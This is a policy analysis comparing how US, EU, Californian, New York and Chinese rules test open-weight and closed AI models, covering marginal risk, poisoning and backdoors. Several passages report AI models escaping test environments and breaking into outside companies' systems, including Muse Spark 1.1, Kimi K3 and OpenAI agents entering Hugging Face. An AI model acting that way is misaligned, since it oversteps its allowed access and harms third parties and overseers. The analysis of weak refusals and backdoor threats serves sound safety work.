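In 2023 President Biden ordered a study of whether to restrict models whose weights anyone can download. The resulting NTIA report, published in July 2024, recommended no restrictions for the time being. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence, compare it with thresholds chosen in advance, and be ready to restrict particular weights if the evidence crossed them. Alan Davidson, who ran the agency, told the Associated Press, "We recognize the importance of open systems" (Fortune, 2024).

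In its report, NTIA judged open weights by marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools. It wrote that no model then available, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, but it thought later models might. The recommendations were not binding, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

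Another Biden rule from the same month would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

### The June order

President Trump signed the current order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of how good AI models are at hacking and to design a voluntary process for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

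The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. It directs agencies to measure only hacking ability, not biological weapons capability or backdoors. It lists "insider risk" among the protections for models held by the government, but this does not cover checking whether an Alder employee tampered with Wren.

The order's section on frontier models also does not authorise a mandatory licence for publishing or distributing a model. But the government used other powers ten days after the signing, when it cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by requiring an export licence. Khawam notes that this applied even to foreigners inside the United States. So testing was voluntary for a hosted model, but the government could still shut the model down by requiring a licence.

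### The August exemption

The exemption for open weights is part of the framework that officials presented to companies on August 4. The White House did not publish the framework, so outsiders know about its contents only from people briefed on the meetings.

*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that the White House framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the government, while Meta and SpaceX might not. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model must also pose a national security risk, but that the framework doesn't clearly define "national security risk" or "state of the art". According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release.

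The Journal describes an exemption for American open models. 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg story, reports that officials told companies Chinese open-weight models would not need testing either. The difference matters little in practice, because testing is voluntary and Washington has no way to make the Chinese developer Moonshot take part.

The framework is also vague about who reviews models. Axios reports that various officials will do it, with no single agency in charge. The Commerce Department runs a separate testing programme. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements to take part. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That timing makes sense for a hosted product. If the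 framework did cover open weights, testing the finished model would give only a lower bound on what a hostile user could get from it, unless the government also retrained a copy.

Some open-weight developers might want a review. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model, or what it would mean if they did.

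### Reasons for the exemption, and signs of a change

The White House does not seem to have given a formal reason. It declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office hosted the August meeting, came closest to an explanation. According to 观察者网, he told a security conference in Las Vegas that the government wanted to support American open-source AI, and that any regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours of completing its process. The second point would count equally against testing closed models.

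Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies the framework might expand to open weights at the same meeting where they announced the exemption. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to make this change. 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED, said that the framework would cover open models once they reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and that a White House official expected this to happen within months.

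If that is the policy, the exemption is in effect a capability threshold, and an open model may already have crossed it. In AISI's December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. But Kimi is Chinese, and the process was designed for American companies that want to stay on good terms with their government. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the White House has changed it since August.

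### Restrictions by country of origin

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists several other ways US officials have considered dealing with Chinese open-weight models. In 2025 the administration considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department weighed putting the models' developers on the Entity List, which cuts companies off from US business unless the government grants a licence. The NSA and the National Cyber Director's office considered advising people not to use the models.

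On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report that recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as users of Chinese models, and warns that removing the models later would take years. The Record described the report that month in "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen".

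These are recommendations, and Congress would have to act on them. The August framework uses a model's origin and release form only to decide which models companies are asked to submit for testing, while the House report would use them to ban models from certain uses. Such a ban requires no testing, because it treats a Chinese model as unsafe whatever a scanner finds. That is defensible for a hospital or a power grid, because a clean scan proves little, but it would not protect them from an American model that somebody had poisoned.

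Derivative models would be hard to regulate by country of origin. Cursor, an American company, built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and then trained it much further. Congress would have to decide whether Composer 2 counts as American or Chinese, and a backdoor in the original weights might survive regardless of how it is classified.

In an earlier policy document, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to assess the systems of America's adversaries for security problems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior". The plan included no matching instruction for American models.

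### What the European Union waives for open models

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some requirements. Providers of general-purpose models must normally document the model, including its training, its testing and the results; give information to companies that build on it; have a policy for complying with copyright law; and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence can skip the first two, but still needs the copyright policy and the data summary. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there.

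None of the waived duties requires a safety test. Under the Act, even a closed provider of an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document the testing it did, not run any particular test. The exemption therefore reduces Alder's paperwork but doesn't change how much testing it must do, which is almost none.

To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, charge nothing for access, and license the model so that people can use, change and redistribute it freely. The Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so those models would not qualify.

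The data summary helps somewhat against poisoning. Under the Commission's template, providers list the websites that supplied the most text, usually the top 10% of domains. If Alder later learned that an attacker had controlled one of those sites, its users could check the list. But an attacker can choose a site too small to be listed, and the summary does not show what Alder collected from each domain or exactly when.

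An open model loses all of this relief once it poses systemic risk. At 3 × 10^25 operations, Wren from the earlier example exceeds the Act's threshold of 10^25, so Alder must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Alder must also reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. These duties are the same for open and closed models.

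The Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will reach the threshold, which can be before training ends. The recitals, the explanatory notes that introduce the Act, call early notice especially important for models planned as open source, because the duties may be harder to enforce after release.

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 appears to have left these provisions unchanged. The Commission's original proposal focused on the rules for high-risk systems and did not amend the open-source relief or the duty to evaluate systemic-risk models.

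### What the Code of Practice asks of open-weight developers

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, explains how to evaluate a model, which the Act itself does not. Companies can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way.

The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It suggests methods such as question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people, but developers can mostly choose which to use.

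The Code has no separate track for open weights, but several passages matter more for them than for a hosted model. Testers must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could. Since a realistic attacker can retrain an open-weight model, this seems to require worst-case fine-tuning tests, though the Code does not say so explicitly. A developer's safeguards must also be robust enough against attacks, such as fine-tuning, given how it plans to release the model. Alder would struggle to argue that its safeguards are adequate for a downloadable model if they consist only of refusals that a million tokens of training can remove. The Code suggests withholding the weights at first as one possible safeguard.

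The Code addresses release form most explicitly in its security rules. Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or delete them, unless the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This exemption follows the logic of marginal risk, since protecting weights does little good when a thief could download a better model. So when a stronger open-weight model is released, closed developers no longer have to protect the weights of models less capable than it.

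This works less well as a defence against tampering. An intruder who alters a mediocre closed model can still harm its customers, even if better models are available to download. The Code's protections against insiders and sabotage, which include checking training data for signs of tampering, are part of the same commitment, so they stop applying in the same cases. The Code sets no test for backdoors in the weights.

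The Act itself mentions poisoning in its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as tools that rank job applicants. Providers of those systems must take measures, where appropriate, against manipulation of training data and pretrained components. From December 2027, these rules will cover a hiring tool built on a backdoored Wren, but the duty falls on the tool's maker, who usually has neither Wren's training data nor Alder's records.

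The EU law principle of proportionality, which forbids measures more burdensome than their purpose justifies, limits how much testing the Commission can demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing in stages. A developer starts with a less demanding test and moves to a more demanding one if the result is unclear or worrying. The paper also suggests that, before any risk estimate exists, regulators could choose the starting point using early signs of risk, including open-source availability. Some of its authors work at the Commission's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

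One example uses three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in public code. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could. BountyBench is closer to the conditions security experts work in, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and seems to cost the most to run.

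The reasoning is sound when a model tries the tasks and fails. But a model can also score badly because it refuses to answer, as the released gpt-oss did on one of OpenAI's biology evaluations. A first test of open weights that takes few resources should therefore use a copy that doesn't refuse, or testing may end too early.

The developer runs most of these tests itself. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer cannot find a qualified one. The AI Office can demand access to a model and evaluate it or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can now fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model, which ends access if the model is hosted but stops only the official download if the weights have been published.

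### First release in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, whether the model is open or closed. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Publishing weights fits that definition at least as well as selling access does.

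SB 53 requires disclosure. Every developer above the threshold must publish basic facts in its transparency report, such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. A developer with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, state how much outside evaluators were involved, and publish and follow a safety framework. The law leaves the choice of tests to the developer but lists the harms to consider, including help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks carried out with little human involvement, and models that escape their developer's control.

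Wren was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. If Alder trained a successor with four times as many operations but earned less than $500 million a year, it could publish the weights in California without safety results, as long as it provided a contact address, a release date and a description of the model.

SB 53 does not mention backdoors, but it requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or theft, which is at least partly about the weights' integrity. As in the European Code, that protection ends once the weights are released.

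The state's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents. Nobody in the state government tests the models. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of publicly available generative AI, free or paid, to post a summary of their training data, including when they collected it and whether they used synthetic data. The summaries are too general to trace a poisoned document, though a company might learn from them that another model generated part of the data.

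New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, relies on disclosure, much like SB 53. It applies to open and closed models, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. As first passed, the act would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have been hardest on developers of open-weight models, who cannot rely on filters or blocked accounts to reduce the risk.

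Congress could override parts of both laws. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft from early June 2026 that would create a federal framework and temporarily block some state AI laws. Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would move federal oversight of frontier AI to a civilian agency, according to Nolan.

### China regulates the service

China's binding rules apply to the services companies offer. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China and exempt those that only develop it. A developer that only published weights would therefore seem to be exempt. Most leading Chinese developers also run a chatbot or an API, so they have to comply. A company that builds a public chatbot on another developer's open weights also has to comply.

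Providers whose services could influence public opinion must assess their safety and register with the internet regulator. The detailed tests come from a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, and which became the basis of a national standard in 2025. It is unusually specific:

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
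| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last two lines are both needed, because a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything. The document lists 31 risks to look for. Many are political, and others include discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy.

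These are the only rules here that set numerical requirements for testing training data, but the requirements are poorly suited to detecting poisoning. If Alder's billion documents include 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of 4,000 has about a 0.1% chance of containing even one. Even then, the data would pass, because up to 160 of the 4,000 items can be unacceptable. The software check would cover about 25 of the poisoned documents, but it searches for prohibited content, which a poisoned document need not contain. The checks measure how much of the data is objectionable, and a backdoor depends on only a few documents, so the checks were presumably never meant to detect poisoning.

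China's separate AI Safety Governance Framework is broader. The first version, from 2024, listed poisoned training data and injected backdoors among the risks, and warned that flaws in a foundation model pass to the models people build on it. The second, from September 2025, covered open-source models in more detail, including the risk that criminals would use them to train malicious models. A third version followed in September 2026. The first two versions are guidance and carry no penalties of their own, so open-weight developers in China have had official warnings about these risks but no matching test to pass.

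### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Releases it covers | Tests it names | Backdoors and tampering | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order and August framework (voluntary) | Closed US models with top hacking skills; open weights reportedly exempt | Classified hacking benchmarks | Absent from the order | The NSA director decides which models count; several officials review them |
| EU, ordinary general-purpose models | Open and closed, with less paperwork for open-source licences | None | No duty to look for them | AI Office |
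| EU, systemic-risk models | Open and closed | Evaluations and adversarial testing, with four risk areas in the Code | The Code asks for checks of training data for tampering, with exceptions | The developer, outside evaluators and the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Open and closed, above 10^26 operations | None; large developers summarise their own assessments | Protection of unreleased weights only | The attorney general enforces disclosure |
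| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Open and closed | Disclosure much like California's | Much as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| China's generative AI rules | Services offered to the public in China, whatever model they use | Samples of training data, answers and refusals | In the governance framework, as a risk | The provider or a contractor, then the internet regulator |

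None of these regimes sets separate tests for published data, pretrained weights and fine-tuned weights. If Alder publishes only its dataset, the European rules for general-purpose models do not apply, because a dataset is not a model. SB 53, the American framework and China's rules for services do not apply either.

If Alder publishes both the pretrained and the fine-tuned Wren, the EU treats them as stages of one model. Alder could therefore assess them together, even though only the fine-tuned version has been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Read carefully, the Code would require Alder to test what an attacker could do with either version, and the results might well be similar. The Code has no equivalent requirement for checking integrity, which would involve comparing weights for the fine-tuned version and examining training records for the pretrained one.

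Fine-tuning services don't have their own category either. In Europe, they fall under the general duty to consider how people will use and attack a systemic-risk model. In the United States, they would presumably count as closed under the reported definition.

China comes closest to separating the stages of training in its rules. A national standard in force since November 2025 covers the security of both pretraining and fine-tuning data. But the standard is organized by training stage, and companies have to meet such standards once they offer a service. It therefore doesn't specify what a developer should test before putting either dataset, or the weights trained on it, online for anyone to download.

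## Should the form of release decide which tests apply?

Whether rules should set different tests for each form of release depends on the danger being tested for, because publishing a model's weights greatly increases some dangers and hardly affects others.

### Equal tests for open and closed models

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that developers should have to reduce the harm their AI models can do in ordinary use, whether or not they publish the weights. Publishing the weights is a separate business decision and doesn't make the model any safer.

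MacCarthy's best example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During cybersecurity tests, it reached the internet because an outside testing company had set up the test environment wrongly, and it then altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and has since done so. If version 1.1 needed testing for this kind of behaviour, so did version 1.2. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

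This argument is hard to rebut when the concern is accidents. An honest user has no reason to remove the safeguards, so a test of the published model is roughly a test of the model they will run.

Misuse is different because the same refusal test reveals much less about a downloadable Wren than about a hosted one. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed that a model's refusals are a poor guide to what a hostile user can get from its weights.

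MacCarthy replies that closed models can also lose their safety features, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that developers should not leave out a safeguard because somebody might remove it. The second point is right, since refusals still protect honest users and deter careless ones. But a regulator who counts a model's refusals would learn little about a version that a criminal has modified. The point about fine-tuning suggests that rules should depend on what a recipient can change, as FAR.AI's researchers proposed when they asked developers to assess the most dangerous version that fine-tuning could produce. Every developer could follow that rule, but it would require much more work from one that publishes weights than from one that only lets users query its model.

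MacCarthy also wants a ban on models that fail safety tests. Critics say a ban would stop only law-abiding users, since anyone else could still find the file. MacCarthy answers that most people depend on hosting sites and cloud companies that US law can reach, and that gun laws improve public safety without disarming every criminal. Companies outside US jurisdiction are a harder problem. MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China and suggests requiring safety tests for access to the US market. A ban would probably make a dangerous model less convenient to use, but it would work much better before publication, when no copies are circulating. Even if the same tests apply to every form of release, a developer that plans to publish weights should therefore finish them earlier.

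Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* against a two-tier system that scrutinizes closed models but lets equally capable open ones through. In 2025, Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks are a poor measure of weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but outsiders couldn't tell without a common test.

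### Lower danger thresholds for open weights

Tse and colleagues argue for stricter treatment of open weights, although three of them work at Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models. Their framework covers only models close to the frontier. Its "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early warnings) come from a companion framework for AI models in general. It then uses four dimensions to determine how large a safety margin an open-weight release needs.

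| Dimension | What it covers | What changes if Alder publishes Wren's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what oversight | Anyone can put Wren into a hospital, a bank or a private project, and Alder cannot enforce limits |
| Threat source | Whoever or whatever could cause harm, including malicious users, human error and the model itself | Wren reaches every kind of attacker at once |
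| Enabling capability | The skills that a harmful plan depends on | Alder must count the skills that a well-resourced attacker could bring out by fine-tuning |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand harm and recover | Defenders also get Wren and can adapt it on their own machines |

The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much danger society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds that amount. The same Wren could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable next year, once hospitals have repaired their systems.

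Tse and colleagues divide possible attackers into four groups: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the original developer's. The more capable groups can share their modified versions of the model, so the least capable attackers are limited only by what the others choose to share.

The assessment puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both from the model and from versions other people may make of it, including malicious ones, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, such as staged release, an API, or access for approved researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, hosting sites and defenders have to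 limit the damage.

The framework calls for an overall judgement and gives no units for any of the four dimensions, so two careful assessors could put Wren in different zones. A developer that wanted to publish could probably find reasons to put it in the green zone.

The case for a lower threshold rests mainly on how long criminals can exploit a dangerous skill that the tests missed. Suppose Alder's tests have a 10% chance of missing such a skill. If Wren is hosted, Alder notices criminals using the skill after two months and blocks them. If Alder publishes the weights, criminals can use it for two years, until Wren is obsolete. The expected period of criminal use is 0.2 months for the hosted model (10% of 2) and 2.4 months for the published one (10% of 24). Because the expected period is 12 times as long for the published model, it makes sense to require either a better test or a wider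 margin of safety before publication.

However, a regulator should not count the same danger twice. Tse and colleagues would lower the threshold partly because people can remove an open model's safeguards. But if Alder has already measured Wren after worst-case fine-tuning, the score includes that danger. Alder would still need some margin because the test might miss something, more people can use the weights, and nobody can recall them. The framework recommends both worst-case tests and lower thresholds but gives no figure for the margin.

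### What does a release add?

By the time the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was published, experts broadly agreed that openness should be judged by marginal risk, the standard NTIA had used in 2024. If criminals can already download a model as good as Wren, publishing Wren helps them little, and the burden of heavy testing would outweigh the harm it prevented.

Tse and colleagues accept much of this argument. They cite a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and accordingly scale their requirements to how an open model compares with the closed frontier. Open models that exceed the frontier need the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. Models that match it need standard evaluations, and models well below it need only simplified ones. The dispute is therefore more about how to measure marginal risk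 than about whether it matters.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the most detailed public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports tests of both kinds of model on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On one of the networks, which requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

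AISI puts less weight on the network results because it tested fewer networks than short tasks, and none of the networks had active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the real gap may be slightly shorter. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar lag for GLM-5.3, Z.AI's next model. Epoch AI had earlier measured an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026.

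These figures lower the estimate for Wren. If Wren matches the best closed models and Alder keeps it closed, another developer will probably publish an equally capable open model four to seven months later. Publishing Wren now would therefore give criminals the dangerous skill only four to seven months early, so the expected extra period of criminal use falls from 2.4 months to between 0.4 and 0.7. That is still two to three and a half times the figure for the hosted version. If Wren only matched the open models already available, the extra period would be close to zero.

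This reasoning treats other developers' decisions as fixed, which makes more sense for a single company than for a government. The lag depends partly on when companies choose to publish, so a rule that covered all of them would lengthen it. A rule that covered only American companies might change it very little, since the open models in AISI's comparison were Chinese.

Open models can also become more dangerous while staying equally far behind closed ones. In December, AISI found that the gap had broadly held while open models had become better at hacking. In April, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest advances AISI had ever seen, and open models made the same advances a few months later. A rule that exempted open models because they were behind would not have required tests of those open models.

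The lag also leaves out price. At advertised prices, one attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker may accept that in exchange for about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Making an existing capability cheaper can therefore add to the risk, so developers should report what an attack costs as well as whether the model can carry it out.

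The choice of benchmark matters even more. According to Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, slightly above the 83.8% for the closed Fable 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether they can turn flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4% against Fable 5's 78.0%. On the scale from Tse and colleagues, GLM-5.3 would need a frontier model's evaluation based on CyberGym but perhaps a lighter one based on ExploitBench, so a developer allowed to choose the benchmark could reduce the testing it had to do.

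Small increases in danger can also add up. If a rule allowed each open release to be 5% more dangerous than the best existing one, ten releases in a row could raise the danger by 63%, even though each one passed. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. A regulator could also compare new models with a fixed level of danger, or with the models available on a fixed date.

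Developers cannot cite marginal risk to skip testing altogether, because someone has to measure how much risk the model adds. Mougan and colleagues note that researchers still have to work out how much information a test must provide, and which cheaper tests are as effective as expensive ones. The marginal risk argument also does not apply to backdoors, because a backdoor planted in Wren is a new danger to its users however many similar models exist. A weak model may therefore need only a light misuse test but still need the usual checks of its data and weights.

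### Lighter treatment and safe harbours

The White House's reported exemption would spare open weights from its review. Two proposals that are friendly to open models keep the tests.

*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (October 2026), from the New York think tank the Manhattan Institute, proposes a safe harbour from antitrust law for leading AI companies. The companies want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and against rivals who copy their models. In return, they would have to agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after it passes an independent risk evaluation. The aim is to give developers an American alternative to the Chinese models that many now use.

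A schedule would put pressure on the evaluators. If a company had to release a model to the public by June, both the company and a government eager to compete with China would want it to pass by then. Publishing older models could ease this pressure, because their marginal risk would have had time to fall. The evaluation would also need to cover more than weapons and hacking. The Manhattan Institute paper criticizes several Chinese models for writing less secure code depending on who the user is. That looks more like an integrity threat than a misuse threat, and a test of dangerous skills would miss it in an American model too.

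In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) objects that restricting access to open models without offering a supervised alternative may push people towards unofficial tools, foreign cloud services or providers beyond the reach of Western law, where there is less oversight. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. For many other countries, downloading a model is the most realistic way to have one they control.

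The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past US export controls, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. People clearly evade bans, but neither figure shows what would happen if a government delayed a release for a month of testing. Gomes also keeps safety evaluations before release as one layer of protection. Gomes mainly hopes for chips that can verify what runs on them, but admits that older hardware would be a problem.

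The cost of testing is a better argument for lighter tests. A university in Brazil could not afford to imitate an attacker with a million dollars to spend, as OpenAI's gpt-oss study did, so requiring it to do so would effectively ban it from publishing its model. Basing requirements on marginal risk solves most of this problem, because universities rarely build models near the frontier. A public institute such as AISI could run the test for those that do.

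Delay also has a downside for defenders. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after leading US models refused to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Danger before release

Safety tests required only at release may come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) contrasts AI with products such as cars, where testing before sale makes sense because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. A test just before release does little about the risk that thieves will steal the weights, employees will misuse the model, or the model itself will pursue goals that nobody gave it.

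In 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from a test environment called ExploitGym and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. This supports the argument because the harm came from testing, as with Muse Spark 1.1, and did not depend on the form of release.

For a worst-case fine-tuning test, Alder trains a copy of Wren that is more dangerous than anything it plans to publish and is an attractive target for thieves. A law that required the test should also require Alder to isolate the copy and protect it from theft.

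Theft can also turn a closed model into an open one. If somebody steals the weights of a hosted Wren and posts them online, nobody will have tested Wren as an open-weight model. Worst-case results are therefore useful to developers of closed models too, because they indicate how well the weights need guarding.

METR wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at the latest. It also recommends forecasting what future models will be able to do, securing weights before building more powerful models, and telling the public how the company manages these risks. METR still considers tests before release likely necessary, though insufficient. There are good reasons for this second round of tests, since release greatly increases the number of people who can use a model, and publishing weights ends the developer's control over it. The first round, before internal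 use, need not depend on the form of release, because Alder may not have chosen one yet.

### Choosing the form after the tests

The developer could also use the test results to decide how to release the model. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) proposes that at each stage a developer choose the most open option the evidence supports. The developer might first give a few approved users access through an API, then open it to the public with monitoring, then offer hosted fine-tuning, and perhaps finally release the weights. A model could stay at any stage, or move on later if defences improved.

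Thinking Machines, an American company, published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, after a similar process. It ran its own safety tests and gave four outside organisations early access. It also fine-tuned copies of the models to comply with harmful requests. These copies gave no new help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and performed much like other open models, so the company judged that publication was unlikely to add material risk. It also considered whether Inkling would be easier to use for harm, for example because it handles images and sound. The decision was fairly easy because stronger models were already available to download. Thinking Machines says it has not yet settled what evidence should justify each step.

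For models that are too dangerous to publish but valuable to scientists, Özcan and colleagues suggest letting approved researchers download them, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with health records. They also suggest closed computing environments, in which researchers can study a model without receiving its weights. A closed environment is safer for a model in the red zone, because one careless or dishonest researcher could make a downloaded file public.

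GLM-5.3 is a harder case because it was close to the frontier in hacking. On August 14, 2026, Z.AI announced the model and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings. GLM-5.3 has the same pretrained weights as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements came from later training. Its score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and Z.AI acknowledged in the model card that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". A rule based only on pretraining would not have covered this change.

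Tse and colleagues present this release as an example of choosing the right channel, and say Z.AI published the weights only when its safety evaluations were complete. Waiting was better than publishing on the first day. But Z.AI announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing, so the delay looks more like a schedule than a test the model could fail. The model card lists many benchmark scores but no results from safety evaluations, so outsiders can't tell which result, if any, would have stopped publication.

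Anthropic's researchers were much more critical. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that the model's safeguards were easy to get around, and conclude that the release significantly increased the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.AI's, but its concern about the model's skills has independent support. They cite an assessment by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, that also rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model at hacking. The weak safeguards matter less than whether Z.AI should have published a model with these skills at all, because better refusals would have deterred casual users but probably not anyone able to retrain the model.

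Two weeks is also a short time for defenders. Anthropic had given trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview in April, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Most of the preparation time before GLM-5.3 therefore came from the lag between closed and open models, and Z.AI's delay added little. The model card listed 410,074 downloads in a month, along with 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

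### How rules could change what developers do

Developers would take any of these rules into account when deciding how to release a model. Suppose a law required a month of government testing for closed models and exempted open ones. A company that earns billions from its API would not give its weights away to save a month. But a company that had not decided how to release its model might publish the weights to avoid the tests, and a company that expected to fail them would gain most from doing so. The developers of the models most in need of testing would then have a reason to publish the weights, which nobody can recall. The effect is probably small while the US review is voluntary, but it would grow if Congress made the tests compulsory and kept the exemption.

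Strict rules for open weights would favour large closed companies. If a full evaluation cost $3 million, it would take 0.03% of annual revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 15% for one earning $20 million. After a bad result, a closed developer could also add filters and release the model anyway, while an open-weight developer would have to change the model itself or not release it.

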